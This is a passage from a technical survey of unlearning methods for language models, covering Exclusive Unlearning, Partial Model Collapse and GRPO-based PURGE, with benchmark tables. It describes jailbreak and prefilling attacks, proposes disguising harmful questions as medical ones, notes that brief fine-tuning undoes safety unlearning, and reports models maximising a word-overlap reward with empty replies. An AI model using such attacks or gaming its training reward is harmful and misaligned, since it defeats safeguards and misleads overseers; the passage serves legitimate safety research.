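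In this version, the sampled text supplies only the contexts. At each position, the loss treats all $V$ tokens alike, regardless of which one the model wrote. The team samples all the text from the original model before training, because the model loses its ability to write normal text as forgetting proceeds. When they used gradient ascent instead, the medical and maths scores fell far below the original model's. The main results in the English paper probably also come from a loss on the whole distribution, since forgetting works there at temperatures of both 1 and 2.

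The experiments use the chat versions of Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and OLMo 2 (1B and 7B). The retain data are 40,000 examples from either MedInstruct-52k, a set of medical instructions, or MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems.

An unlearned model answers forgotten inputs with gibberish, which the system replaces with "I can't answer the instruction." The system detects gibberish by measuring how spread out the model's predictions are at 32 positions of the output. The published examples of gibberish don't look like uniform choices from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, because "calming" appears in four of the five. Training seems to have spread the probability over a limited set of words. In practice, this was enough for detection, and changing the detection threshold had almost no effect on safety.

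### Harmful requests that nobody listed

Sasaki and colleagues gave a model 100 examples each of general instructions from Alpaca, medical instructions, school science questions from ARC-Easy, harmful questions, and the same harmful questions in jailbreak wording, to see which inputs it treats as forgotten. They show the results as a map of the model's internal states, without counts, so the table gives benchmark scores for the same kinds of input. The scores are for Llama 3.2 1B with medicine as the retained subject. Conventional unlearning here means gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful questions and answers, with the same medical retain data.

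| Input | Measure | Original model | Conventional unlearning | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.367 | 0.390 | 0.361 |
| Medical | GPT-5's rating of free answers, out of 5 | 3.26 | no score | 3.78 |
| ARC-Easy | Accuracy | 0.586 | no score | 0.411 |
| Alpaca | none | no score | no score | no score |
| Harmful | Unsafe answers | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
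| Harmful, jailbreak wording | Unsafe answers | 52.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

Both methods stop unsafe answers to plain questions, but they differ on jailbreaks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the range of inputs each method covers. Conventional unlearning disables answers to harmful questions and similar inputs, but a jailbreak makes a harmful question resemble the ordinary requests that the model still answers. Exclusive Unlearning disables answers to most ordinary requests too, so the disguised question is unlikely to get a useful answer.

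The next table gives the share of unsafe answers to 2,000 jailbreak prompts, again with medicine as the retained subject. Eraser applies gradient ascent to harmful questions surrounded by random text, SKU subtracts a harmful direction from the weights, and DPO trains the model to prefer safe answers.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 29.2% |
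| Medical training only | 48.6% | 60.3% | 39.2% | 45.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 28.6% |
| Conventional unlearning | 21.0% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 42.1% |
| Eraser | 17.2% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
| SKU | 11.9% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Medical training alone made three of the four models less safe, while Exclusive Unlearning made them safer than they were before that training. When mathematics was the retained subject, the rate for Exclusive Unlearning on these prompts was again at most 0.1%. Conventional unlearning did equally well in this setting on OLMo 1B, at 0.0%, but its rate on OLMo 7B was 42.0%.

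All 20 jailbreak templates come from earlier research, so none of them targets a medical model. If a jailbreak works by making a question resemble those the model still answers, the obvious attack here is to make a harmful question look medical. Some harmful questions, such as how to poison someone without leaving a trace, are already medical. The retain loss protects the knowledge needed to answer them, and the reported tests don't measure these questions separately.

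Since the system ends in a fixed refusal, a simpler option is to train a model to refuse everything outside its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to do this. In one test, Mistral 7B had to accept only maths and programming requests. After fine-tuning on sample refusals, it rejected 99% of unwanted requests of the kinds seen in training, but only 52% of those of other kinds. A small classifier using the model's internal activations rejected 93% of unwanted requests of those other kinds, along with 4% of allowed requests.

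Fine-tuning became much more reliable when the refusal examples were more varied, and free writing is an easy source of variety. Sasaki and colleagues don't compare their method with a classifier. One advantage of their method is that removing the refusal message from an unlearned model only exposes the gibberish, while anyone with the weights can switch a classifier off.

### How varied should the text be?

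Sasaki and colleagues changed one sampling setting at a time for Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 217 harmful questions and to the same questions in 20 jailbreak wordings each. The original model gave unsafe answers to 8.8% of the plain questions and 51.1% of the jailbreak versions.

| Change | Plain questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None (settings as above) | 0.0% | 0.3% |
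| Temperature 0.7 | 30.9% | 21.6% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Temperature 5.0 | 22.6% | 7.6% |
| $k=500$ | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| No top-k limit | 28.1% | 61.6% |
| User message of 16 tokens | 0.0% | 39.9% |
| User message of 256 tokens | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 4,000 texts | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| 20,000 texts | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| 80,000 texts | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Sampling does not work well when the temperature is too low or too high. If the sampled text only supplies contexts, this is probably because forgetting extends to prompts that resemble those contexts. At a temperature of 0.7, the model keeps generating similar messages, which leave many kinds of prompt uncovered. When the temperature is too high, it generates strings that no user would type.

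The top-k limit matters so much because a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and there are very many of them. Suppose a model gives 99% of its probability to its 100 likeliest tokens and spreads the last 1% evenly over the other 128,000. At a temperature of 2, it samples from those 128,000 at least 78% of the time. Without the limit, most of the "self-generated" text is close to random, and unlearning did nothing against jailbreaks.

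Unlearning with short user messages left the model open to jailbreaks but not to plain questions, perhaps because jailbreak prompts are long. The length of the replies hardly mattered. A sampling temperature of 1.0 did at least as well as the 2.0 used in the main experiments, so the method doesn't need unusually random text.

The model's own text also produced stronger forgetting than passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large and varied text collection. This advantage does not seem to depend on the text having the same chat format as the test questions. In the Japanese paper, 佐々木 and colleagues found the model's own text more effective than either corpus even when the model wrote without a chat format, starting from only the token that opens a text.

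Using the model's own text as forget data may also protect retained abilities better than using an outside corpus, which contains plenty of text the model never memorised. Kim and colleagues found this kind of forget data especially damaging. However, Sasaki and colleagues report only safety scores for their sampling experiments, so the effect of each setting on medical ability is unknown.

### Losses outside and inside medicine

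The models that kept medicine lost most of their other measured abilities. Each cell gives the score before and after.

| Model | GSM8K maths | MMLU | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.13 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.59 / 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.57 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.43 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.53 |
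| OLMo 7B | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.48 |

Random guessing scores 0.25 on the last three tests. The method is meant to cause these losses, so by its own standard, the model's remaining ability on ARC-Easy means that the forgetting is incomplete.

Within medicine, however, the method should cause no losses. The next table compares the original models, models with medical training only, and the unlearned models. Accuracy is the average over four medical multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores roughly 0.27. Usefulness is GPT-5's rating, out of 5, of free-form answers to medical instructions like those in the retain data.

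| Model | Accuracy: original | Medical training only | Exclusive Unlearning | Usefulness: original | Medical training only | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.367 | 0.382 | 0.361 | 2.73 | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| Llama 3B | 0.429 or 0.477 | 0.450 | 0.447 | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.14 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.354 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.506 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.31 |

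Forgetting everything else reduced accuracy only slightly compared with medical training alone. Two different baselines have been published for the original 3B model. Against the 0.429 baseline, the model gained 4% after unlearning, and against the 0.477 baseline, it lost 6%. The 0.429 figure also appears as the score of an unlearned version of the model, which suggests a copying error.

Free answers lost more usefulness than their average rating shows. For OLMo 7B, the average over accuracy, usefulness, clarity and brevity fell only from 4.17 to 4.12, because a 0.29 rise in brevity partly offset a 0.39 drop in usefulness. On real patients' questions from a separate collection, usefulness fell from 3.08 to 2.65. Medical training alone lowered it to 2.63, so the retain data themselves caused that loss, perhaps by teaching the model to give short answers.

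The retained maths scores mostly matched those after maths training alone, except that Llama 3B solved 60% of the GSM8K problems instead of 66%. These tests are lenient because MetaMathQA consists of rewritten training problems from GSM8K and MATH, two of the three benchmarks.

The weight $\lambda$ on forgetting also affects the model's retained abilities. For OLMo 7B, raising it from 0.2 to 0.95 lowered medical accuracy from 0.480 to 0.448, while jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time at every setting. A weight of 0.2 would have been enough for that model, but at that weight Llama 1B still answered 9% of plain harmful questions.

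### Just outside the retain data

What a model keeps doesn't match what a person would count as medicine. Sasaki and colleagues list general inputs that their model did not treat as forgotten, and explain them by their closeness to medicine. This explanation fits questions about what to eat when sick and what genes consist of, but not an apology email for a late order, a role-play about surviving an apocalypse or a question about nuclear fusion.

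The MMLU results suggest that OLMo 7B lost some of the medical knowledge it was meant to keep. About 12% of MMLU questions are on health subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. If the model had kept its original accuracy of 0.44 on these and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 0.27. It scored 0.23, so it probably lost much of this knowledge, or at least the ability to show it in MMLU's format. Scores by subject would show whether its accuracy on the health questions fell.

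Many medical tasks also require non-medical abilities. Calculating how many millilitres of a drug to give a child weighing 18 kilograms takes arithmetic as well as medical knowledge, and the medical models scored almost zero on arithmetic problems. The medical retain data may include enough dose calculations to preserve this skill, but none of the reported tests measures it separately.

*RA$^2$* (2026) documents this kind of failure in ordinary unlearning, where a model can keep its MMLU score but fail at a harmless task when the prompt includes a name, a citation or a second question close to the removed subject. Exclusive Unlearning removes nearly every subject except one, so a patient who mentions their programming job while asking about wrist pain might get gibberish in reply.

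Matching the retain data closely to the abilities at risk helps somewhat. In experiments on forgetting single entities, *From Anchors to Supervision* compared generic Wikipedia text with data about neighbouring entities as retain data. The matched data raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.564 to 0.584 with one training method and from 0.603 to 0.616 with another.

If a developer discovers a gap after release, fine-tuning the model on the missing task can undo the unlearning. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on just 400 general instructions from Alpaca, the share of successful attacks rose to about 40%. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a similar problem in small networks trained on artificial tasks. They removed as many neurons as they could while keeping a wanted skill recoverable through brief retraining,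 but they could often partly recover the unwanted skill too. To add the missing task safely, the developer would probably have to extend the retain data and repeat the unlearning from the original model.

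## Training towards the model's own answers: Partial Model Collapse

Partial Model Collapse (PMC) trains a model towards some of the text it wrote itself, whereas BS-S and Exclusive Unlearning train it away from such text. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. For each question in the forget set, PMC samples several answers, picks the one least like the model's original answer, and trains on it in the ordinary way. On TOFU, PMC offered a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than six other methods, and it avoided two side effects that the researchers found in NPO. However, its training reward is almost the same as the test score, and an empty answer gets the maximum score on both.

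### Model collapse and Lemma 1

Model collapse is the loss of variety in a generative model trained repeatedly on its own output. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *A gentle introduction to collapse-based machine unlearning*, explain it with a lottery machine that holds equal numbers of balls in ten colours. Someone draws 100 balls, refills the machine in the proportions drawn, and repeats this many times. Chance makes some colours more common in each round, and a colour missing from one draw can never return, so eventually only one colour remains.

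If 10% of the balls are red, the expected share of red balls in the next machine is also 10%, just as the average gradient is zero when training on plain samples. Collapse comes from random errors, which accumulate until colours disappear. More draws per round make the errors smaller and the collapse slower. With two equally common colours and 100 draws per round, a standard approximation from population genetics gives an average of about 140 rounds until one colour is left.

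Suppose now that red, blue and green should disappear while the other seven colours stay. One keeps a fixed set $D_C$ of balls in those seven colours and adds it to every draw before refilling the machine. Scholten and colleagues prove, as Lemma 1, that the share of every colour outside the fixed set then tends to zero:

$$\pi_t(i) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty, \text{ for every category } i \text{ not in } D_C$$

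They attribute this loss mainly to the same random errors, but the fixed set also lowers the unwanted shares on average. With $m$ fixed balls and $n$ drawn ones, the expected share of an unwanted colour is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{t+1}(i)\mid\pi_t\right] = \frac{n}{n+m}\,\pi_t(i)$$

If $m$ equals $n$, the share halves each round, so a share of 10% shrinks to about 0.01% after ten rounds. The random errors are needed only to bring the share to exactly zero.

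A language model has no such fixed set for a question it should forget. Finding out what a model that had never learned about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would reply requires retraining one. PMC uses a selection rule instead, so Lemma 1 doesn't apply to it directly.

### Selecting an answer and training on it

For each forget question $q$, PMC does the following:

1. It samples $n$ answers from the current model. Scholten and colleagues used between 1 and 20 samples, mostly with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5.
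2. It gives each answer $x$ a reward, $r(x) = 1-\text{ROUGE-L}(x, y_o)$, where $y_o$ is the original model's greedy answer. An answer that shares no words with $y_o$ gets the maximum reward of 1.
3. It keeps the answer $\hat x$ with the highest reward, or the first one sampled if there is a tie.
4. It trains the model to make $\hat x$ more likely, and adds ordinary training on the retain set with a weight of $\lambda$.

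PMC is on-policy because it samples new answers throughout training. Scholten and colleagues' objective for one round amounts to

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_p\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q\sim p_f,\;\hat x\sim s_t(q)}\left[\log p(\hat x\mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,x)\sim p_r}\left[\log p(x\mid q)\right]\Big\}$$

Here $p_t$ is the current model, $p_r$ is the distribution of retained questions and answers, $p_f$ is the distribution of forget questions, and $s_t(q)$ is the distribution of the selected answer to $q$. To select an answer, the current model samples $n$ answers to $q$, and the Bradley-Terry model picks answer $x_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x_i)/\tau}$. This $\tau$ is separate from the sampling temperature. The experiments use the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, where the answer with the highest reward is always picked.

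Making the chosen answer more likely lowers the probability of the others through the softmax. If training can adjust each logit separately, one step towards a chosen token $c$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left(\mathbb{1}[v=c]-p_v\right)$$

Suppose the five tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, and that the first begins the original answer and the third begins the chosen one. With $\eta=1$, the third token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30, while the first token's falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The decrease in the first token's logit is proportional to its probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes rare. Gradient ascent on the first token would still lower its logit by almost $\eta$ at every step once it was rare.

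### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Theorem 1 states that the answers to forget questions converge to the maximum reward $r^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t(x\mid q)}\left[e^{r(x)}\right]\to e^{r^*}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{x\sim p_t(x\mid q)}\left[e^{r(x)}\right]\to 0$$

The proof follows from how selection changes the probability of an answer in one round. With $\tau=1$, the new probability is the old one multiplied by

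$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_{n-1})}\right]$$

Here $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$, and the average is over the $n-1$ other answers that the current model samples. The factor is larger for answers with higher rewards, so the expected reward keeps rising. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. With ten samples, one round raises this share to about 2.3%. Always picking the best answer raises it much faster, to 9.6% after one round, 63% after two and more than 99.9% after three.

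The theorem has several assumptions:

- The reward is bounded.
- No question belongs to both the forget set and the retain set.
- The original model gives some probability to answers with the maximum reward.
- Training has no sampling errors, and the model can fit any distribution exactly.

The result holds without sampling errors, so the forgetting it describes comes from selection, not from the random errors that made the lottery machine collapse. With an exact fit, training on one question can't affect the answer to another, so the theorem can't show whether a real model keeps its other abilities.

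The assumption about the original model is harder to meet in practice than in theory, because a softmax gives every answer some probability but training can select only answers that appear among the samples. In one set of runs, Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum reward, and with ten it took until the eighth epoch. With fewer samples, it settled on answers with lower rewards. Scholten and colleagues say that a judge model would have to check whether those answers still contain the fact.

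### The original answer is still in the reward

PMC doesn't need the listed answer, which is useful when a company has already deleted the record or can't tell which documents taught the model a fact. It does need the original model's answer, because the reward compares every sample with it. On TOFU, the original models' answers to the forget questions nearly match the listed ones, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.92 to 0.99. PMC therefore uses much the same information as NPO, but it uses that information to rank samples, while NPO trains against it directly. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that early samples may also contain the secret.

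Because ROUGE-L gives every word equal weight, the reward can be higher for a leak than for a harmless answer. Suppose the original answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." The paraphrase "She mainly writes in English" gets a reward of about 0.8, while the false answer "She typically writes her books in Chinese to reach a global audience" gets only about 0.3. An answer with the maximum reward cannot contain the word "English", but a model that converges to a lower reward may have switched from the original wording to a paraphrase. Li and colleagues found the same failure with NPO.

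The reward can also fail if the original model's most likely answer doesn't contain the secret. For example, a model might give a wrong address for a private person in most of its answers and the right one in 5%. PMC would move the model away from the wrong address and could select the right one.

Scholten and colleagues also tried a reward that favours the sample least similar to the other samples, without using the original answer. They measured similarity with self-BLEU, another word-overlap score. With Llama 3.2 3B, this reward kept more utility in one comparison. The answers they checked by hand no longer contained the facts, but they did not measure this with a judge.

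### Forgetting and utility on TOFU

The main experiments use the 10% split of TOFU with Phi-1.5, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B. The comparison methods are gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, DPO, and training on the fixed reply "I don't know." Scholten and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and ran each setting with five random seeds. For Gemma, they used one seed and left out NPO and DPO.

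"Unlearn quality" measures forgetting as 100% minus the average ROUGE-L score on the forget questions and their paraphrases. Utility is the average ROUGE-L score on retained authors, real authors and world facts. Plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve for each method. For all three models, PMC's curve extended beyond the other methods' curves, combining strong forgetting with utility close to its level before unlearning.

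The comparison favours PMC because PMC is trained on almost exactly the quantity that the test measures. The reward is 100% minus the ROUGE-L score against the original answer, which is nearly the same as the listed one. Llama 3.2 3B usually learned to end its reply immediately on forget questions and their paraphrases. An empty reply shares no words with the listed answer, so it scores 100%.

A score of 100% is also far higher than retraining would produce. Before learning anything about TOFU's invented authors, Phi, Llama and Gemma scored 58%, 75% and 66% on unlearn quality, because even an answer given without that knowledge shares some words with the listed one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, distinguish suppressing outputs from matching a retrained model, and link the second to privacy law. Scholten and colleagues cite privacy law as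 a reason for their research but aim only to remove information from the outputs. They leave open whether PMC brings a model closer to one that never saw the data.

The tests of general abilities were MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The table gives accuracy for the original models before training on TOFU and for the models after PMC.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
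| Phi-1.5, original | 0.446 | 0.762 | 0.417 |
| Phi-1.5, PMC | 0.428 | 0.689 | 0.406 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 0.437 | 0.738 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PMC | 0.434 | 0.723 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 3 12B, original | 0.608 | 0.835 | 0.715 |
| Gemma 3 12B, PMC | 0.603 | 0.842 | 0.693 |

Most of the losses are small, but Phi lost 10% of its score on ARC-Easy. These differences combine the effects of learning TOFU and then unlearning part of it. Learning TOFU had already lowered Phi's score on questions about real authors from 0.66 to 0.44, so PMC may have caused only part of the loss on ARC-Easy. Scores measured after learning TOFU but before unlearning would separate the two effects.

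PMC also did better than SimNPO in a pilot experiment on a reduced version of MUSE's news articles. Scholten and colleagues draw no conclusions from it because they think MUSE's questions test the removed text too narrowly.

### Leakage over 100 sampled answers

To test for leaks under repeated sampling, Scholten and colleagues drew 100 answers to each forget question from Llama 3.2 3B. They took the highest ROUGE-L score for each question and averaged these scores over all questions. The model leaked much less after PMC than after NPO, SimNPO or DPO. After DPO, it gave the entire listed answer to a few questions.

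The model trained to reply "I don't know" also leaked little at first. Scholten and colleagues then made each reply begin with "The answer is:", an attack known as prefilling. This skips the opening words of the refusal, and the "I don't know" model leaked a lot. Under the same attack, nearly all replies from the model trained with PMC still had no overlap with the listed answers.

PMC had changed more than the first few words of the reply. But the training settings were the same as in a run that reached the maximum reward within 50 steps, and Llama usually reached that reward by giving empty replies. If Llama also learned to give empty replies here, the attack shows that it also stops after "The answer is:". A prefix closer to the original wording, such as "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", would be a harder test because PMC rarely trains on what follows these words once the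 model has stopped writing them.

### Forget-set words in WikiText

Forgetting that John Doe is a carpenter shouldn't stop a model from using the word "carpenter" in other sentences. To test for such damage, Scholten and colleagues took 100 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared the probabilities that two models gave to the tokens that also occur in the forget set. One model was Phi-1.5 after unlearning, and the other was Phi-1.5 trained only on the retain set.

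After NPO, the probability was lower by 0.12 on average, and it fell to almost zero for many tokens that the comparison model had predicted with near certainty. After PMC, the changes were small and centred on zero.

This is clear evidence that NPO damaged the model's predictions on unrelated text, but it doesn't show that the damage was specific to the forgotten words. The 400 listed answers contain many of the most common English words, and Scholten and colleagues report no results for words outside the forget set, so NPO may have lowered confidence on ordinary text in general.

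NPO might also have done less damage with a larger $\beta$, which would make its updates shrink sooner. The paper lists values of at most 0.2. The test covers one training run per method and compares PMC only with NPO.

### The least likely choice

If unlearning suppresses the correct answer too much, an attacker can exploit this in a multiple-choice question by picking the answer that is least likely under the model. Scholten and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn 84 forget questions into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer rephrased. They scored each choice by the model's inverse perplexity on the text of that choice, then scaled the four scores to add up to one.

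After NPO, the least likely choice was often the right answer, particularly when its probability was close to zero. This pattern did not appear after PMC. This difference fits the one-token calculation, in which PMC pushes less on the original answer as that answer becomes rare.

Scholten and colleagues report no results for the opposite attack, which picks the *most* likely choice. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) require that the correct answer rank neither consistently first nor consistently last. They point out that a model trained to refuse may still identify the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

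PMC could have this weakness. In the example that Scholten and colleagues gave ChatGPT, all four choices begin with "The author's full name is" and differ only in the name. Moving the model away from this wording makes all four choices less likely but doesn't necessarily change their order, so the correct name could still rank first.

### Would suppressing sampled answers have the same side effects?

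Penalising ordinary words along with the secret caused the failures on questions containing "please", and it probably caused the damage on WikiText too. BS-S is therefore likely to cause similar damage, spread over the wider range of words in its sampled answers. Its retain loss would limit this, but NPO also had a retain loss in these experiments.

The effect on the least-likely-choice test is harder to predict. If the samples include wrong answers such as "Chinese", suppressing them makes the other choices less likely too, so the correct one stands out less. If most samples are paraphrases of the correct answer, suppressing them makes the rephrased correct choice even less likely. BS-S also keeps suppressing the listed answer throughout training.

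Li and colleagues report neither test for BS-T or BS-S, and no other group appears to have published one by December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from code generation, where Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to stop two DeepSeek-Coder models from recommending software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the name of such a package.

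Their versions of gradient ascent and NPO suppress invented package names that the models themselves generated. They also tested PMC and their own method, Adaptive Unlearning, which suppresses invented names, reinforces real ones and trains on the surrounding text to keep it stable. A variant leaves out the reinforcement. Coding is the average score on four programming tests, and drift is the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary code.

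| Method | 7B: invented packages | 7B: coding | 7B: drift on code | 16B: invented packages | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 67.0 | none | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 0.003 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 0.019 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| PMC | 11.8% | 51.7 | 0.006 | 16.7% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive Unlearning without reinforcement | 12.4% | 68.7 | 0.020 | 7.1% | 62.0 |
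| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 0.080 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

Gradient ascent on self-generated text caused almost no loss of coding ability, but it penalised only names missing from a package registry, whereas BS-S penalises every word of a sampled answer. Adaptive Unlearning without reinforcement used the same selection and still lowered the larger model's score by 15 points, so suppressing only the unwanted words doesn't always protect other abilities.

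In this test, PMC cut the smaller model's coding score by 15 points, although it changed the model's predictions on ordinary code less than NPO did. One wrong token can make a program fail, so a small average change in predictions can still greatly reduce the score. Similarly, PMC's small changes in probability on WikiText don't prove that the model can still carry out longer tasks.

The test doesn't refute the results on TOFU. Scholten and colleagues designed PMC for a known set of questions with short answers. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 programming prompts, tested on new ones, and didn't specify which preference function they used.

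### A temporary loss of utility, and other costs

Scholten and colleagues saw PMC's utility drop markedly in the epoch when the answers to the forget questions collapsed, then recover quickly. The drop occurred in all three models. They suggest that training moves to a separate region of good weights, with worse models on the straight line between the old weights and the new, but they haven't tested this.

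A simpler possible explanation is that when hundreds of forget questions suddenly get the same kind of reply, the model may start giving it to retained questions too, until the retain loss teaches it to tell the two sets of questions apart. Measuring how often retained questions get these replies during the drop would test this.

Whatever the cause, the choice of checkpoint matters, because stopping at the collapse would leave a damaged model. The timing also varies. Llama reached the maximum reward within two epochs in one run, while Gemma had not reached it after ten in another. Using gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that shouldn't affect the results, also gave completely different training curves with the same settings and random seed. This makes the results of the single-run tests of leakage and side effects less certain.

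Sampling adds compute. On one H200 GPU, 20 epochs took about 40 minutes for Phi and about 20 minutes for Llama, whose empty replies are quick to generate. Ten epochs took about 200 minutes for Gemma. PMC was slower than the other methods for Phi and comparable in speed for the two larger models.

The final answers fall into three groups: invented facts, gibberish and refusals such as "There is no public information." BS-S can produce gibberish because its sampled part pushes the model towards random text. PMC instead concentrates probability on a few answers, but its reward doesn't require them to be true or readable. Scholten and colleagues suggest rewarding refusals or penalising invention and gibberish. Empty replies, which Llama produced, would also need to be penalised.

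They leave tests of relearning to future research, and other methods have failed such tests. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), more than 100 steps of training on part of the forget set could reverse NPO's unlearning. *BLADE* (2026) trained models unlearned with its own method and with a rival, PDU, on TOFU's forget set for one epoch, and the unlearning weakened in both cases. PMC might be just as easy to reverse, since it can succeed by teaching the model to reply differently while the parameters still connect Hsiao Yun-Hwa with English.

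## Correcting the model's answers as they are sampled: rewards and distillation

PMC keeps the sampled answer with the highest reward and discards the rest. Other methods learn from every sampled answer, either by rewarding some answers more than others or by having a second model, called a teacher, correct each token. Like BS-S, both approaches sample from the model as it changes, but neither penalises an answer just because the model is confident in it.

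### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning. For each question $x$:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$.
2. A reward function gives each answer a number, $r_1$ to $r_G$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

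$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y_j|}\min\big(\rho_j^i A_j,\ \text{clip}(\rho_j^i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\big)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

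Here $\rho_j^i$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in one round of updates. The KL term keeps the model close to a reference model.

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it leaves out the secret and 0 if it reveals it. If two of eight sampled answers leave it out, those two have advantages of 1.73 and the other six have advantages of −0.58. Once all eight leave it out, every advantage is zero and the reward stops changing the model. BS-S has no such stopping point, so it can keep suppressing harmless answers after its targets have drifted.

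### PURGE: rewarding answers that avoid a list of terms

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use this yes-or-no reward in a method called PURGE. To make a model forget Stephen King, they do the following:

1. They ask the model an existing set of questions about King and collect its answers.
2. GPT-4 extracts names, titles and other terms from the answers that are characteristic of King. The researchers check this list and keep the 50 most descriptive terms.
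3. GRPO trains the model on the questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that contains none of the listed terms and 0 for any other answer.

As with Reveal-and-Release, the forget data will miss any fact that the model doesn't mention in the first step.

PURGE was tested with Phi-3 Mini on the famous people in RWKU. The first three scores below measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces.

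| Method | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Jailbreak questions about the person (lower is better) | Related questions (higher is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 | 0.680 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.488 | 0.584 | 0.539 | 0.681 |
| Training on refusals | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.544 | 0.676 |
| NPO | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 | 0.683 |
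| PURGE | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 | 0.644 |

PURGE kept nearly all the related knowledge but lowered the score on direct questions by only a fifth. NPO halved that score and lost 15% of the related knowledge. PURGE also had the lowest MMLU accuracy in the table. Gradient ascent had almost no effect, probably because its learning rate was only $6\times10^{-8}$.

On TOFU, PURGE preserved utility almost perfectly, at 0.599, but caused hardly any forgetting. The Truth Ratio on the forget questions rose only from 0.475 to 0.484, compared with 0.627 for the retrained model.

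Zaradoukas and colleagues claim that PURGE needs up to 46 times fewer tokens per person than other methods. They count the text in the forget data but not the many answers the model generates during training.

The published answers show that a word list works only in part. Asked for King's first novel, the unlearned model answered "The Sun Also Rises", a Hemingway novel. Asked for the title of Marie Osmond's first single, "Paper Roses", it answered "Paper Rosie", which could pass a check for the exact title but still gives most of it away. Asked for the pen name used by the writer of *The Stand*, it replied "Stephen King", naming the author it was meant to forget. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward works on surface wording and can miss paraphrases.

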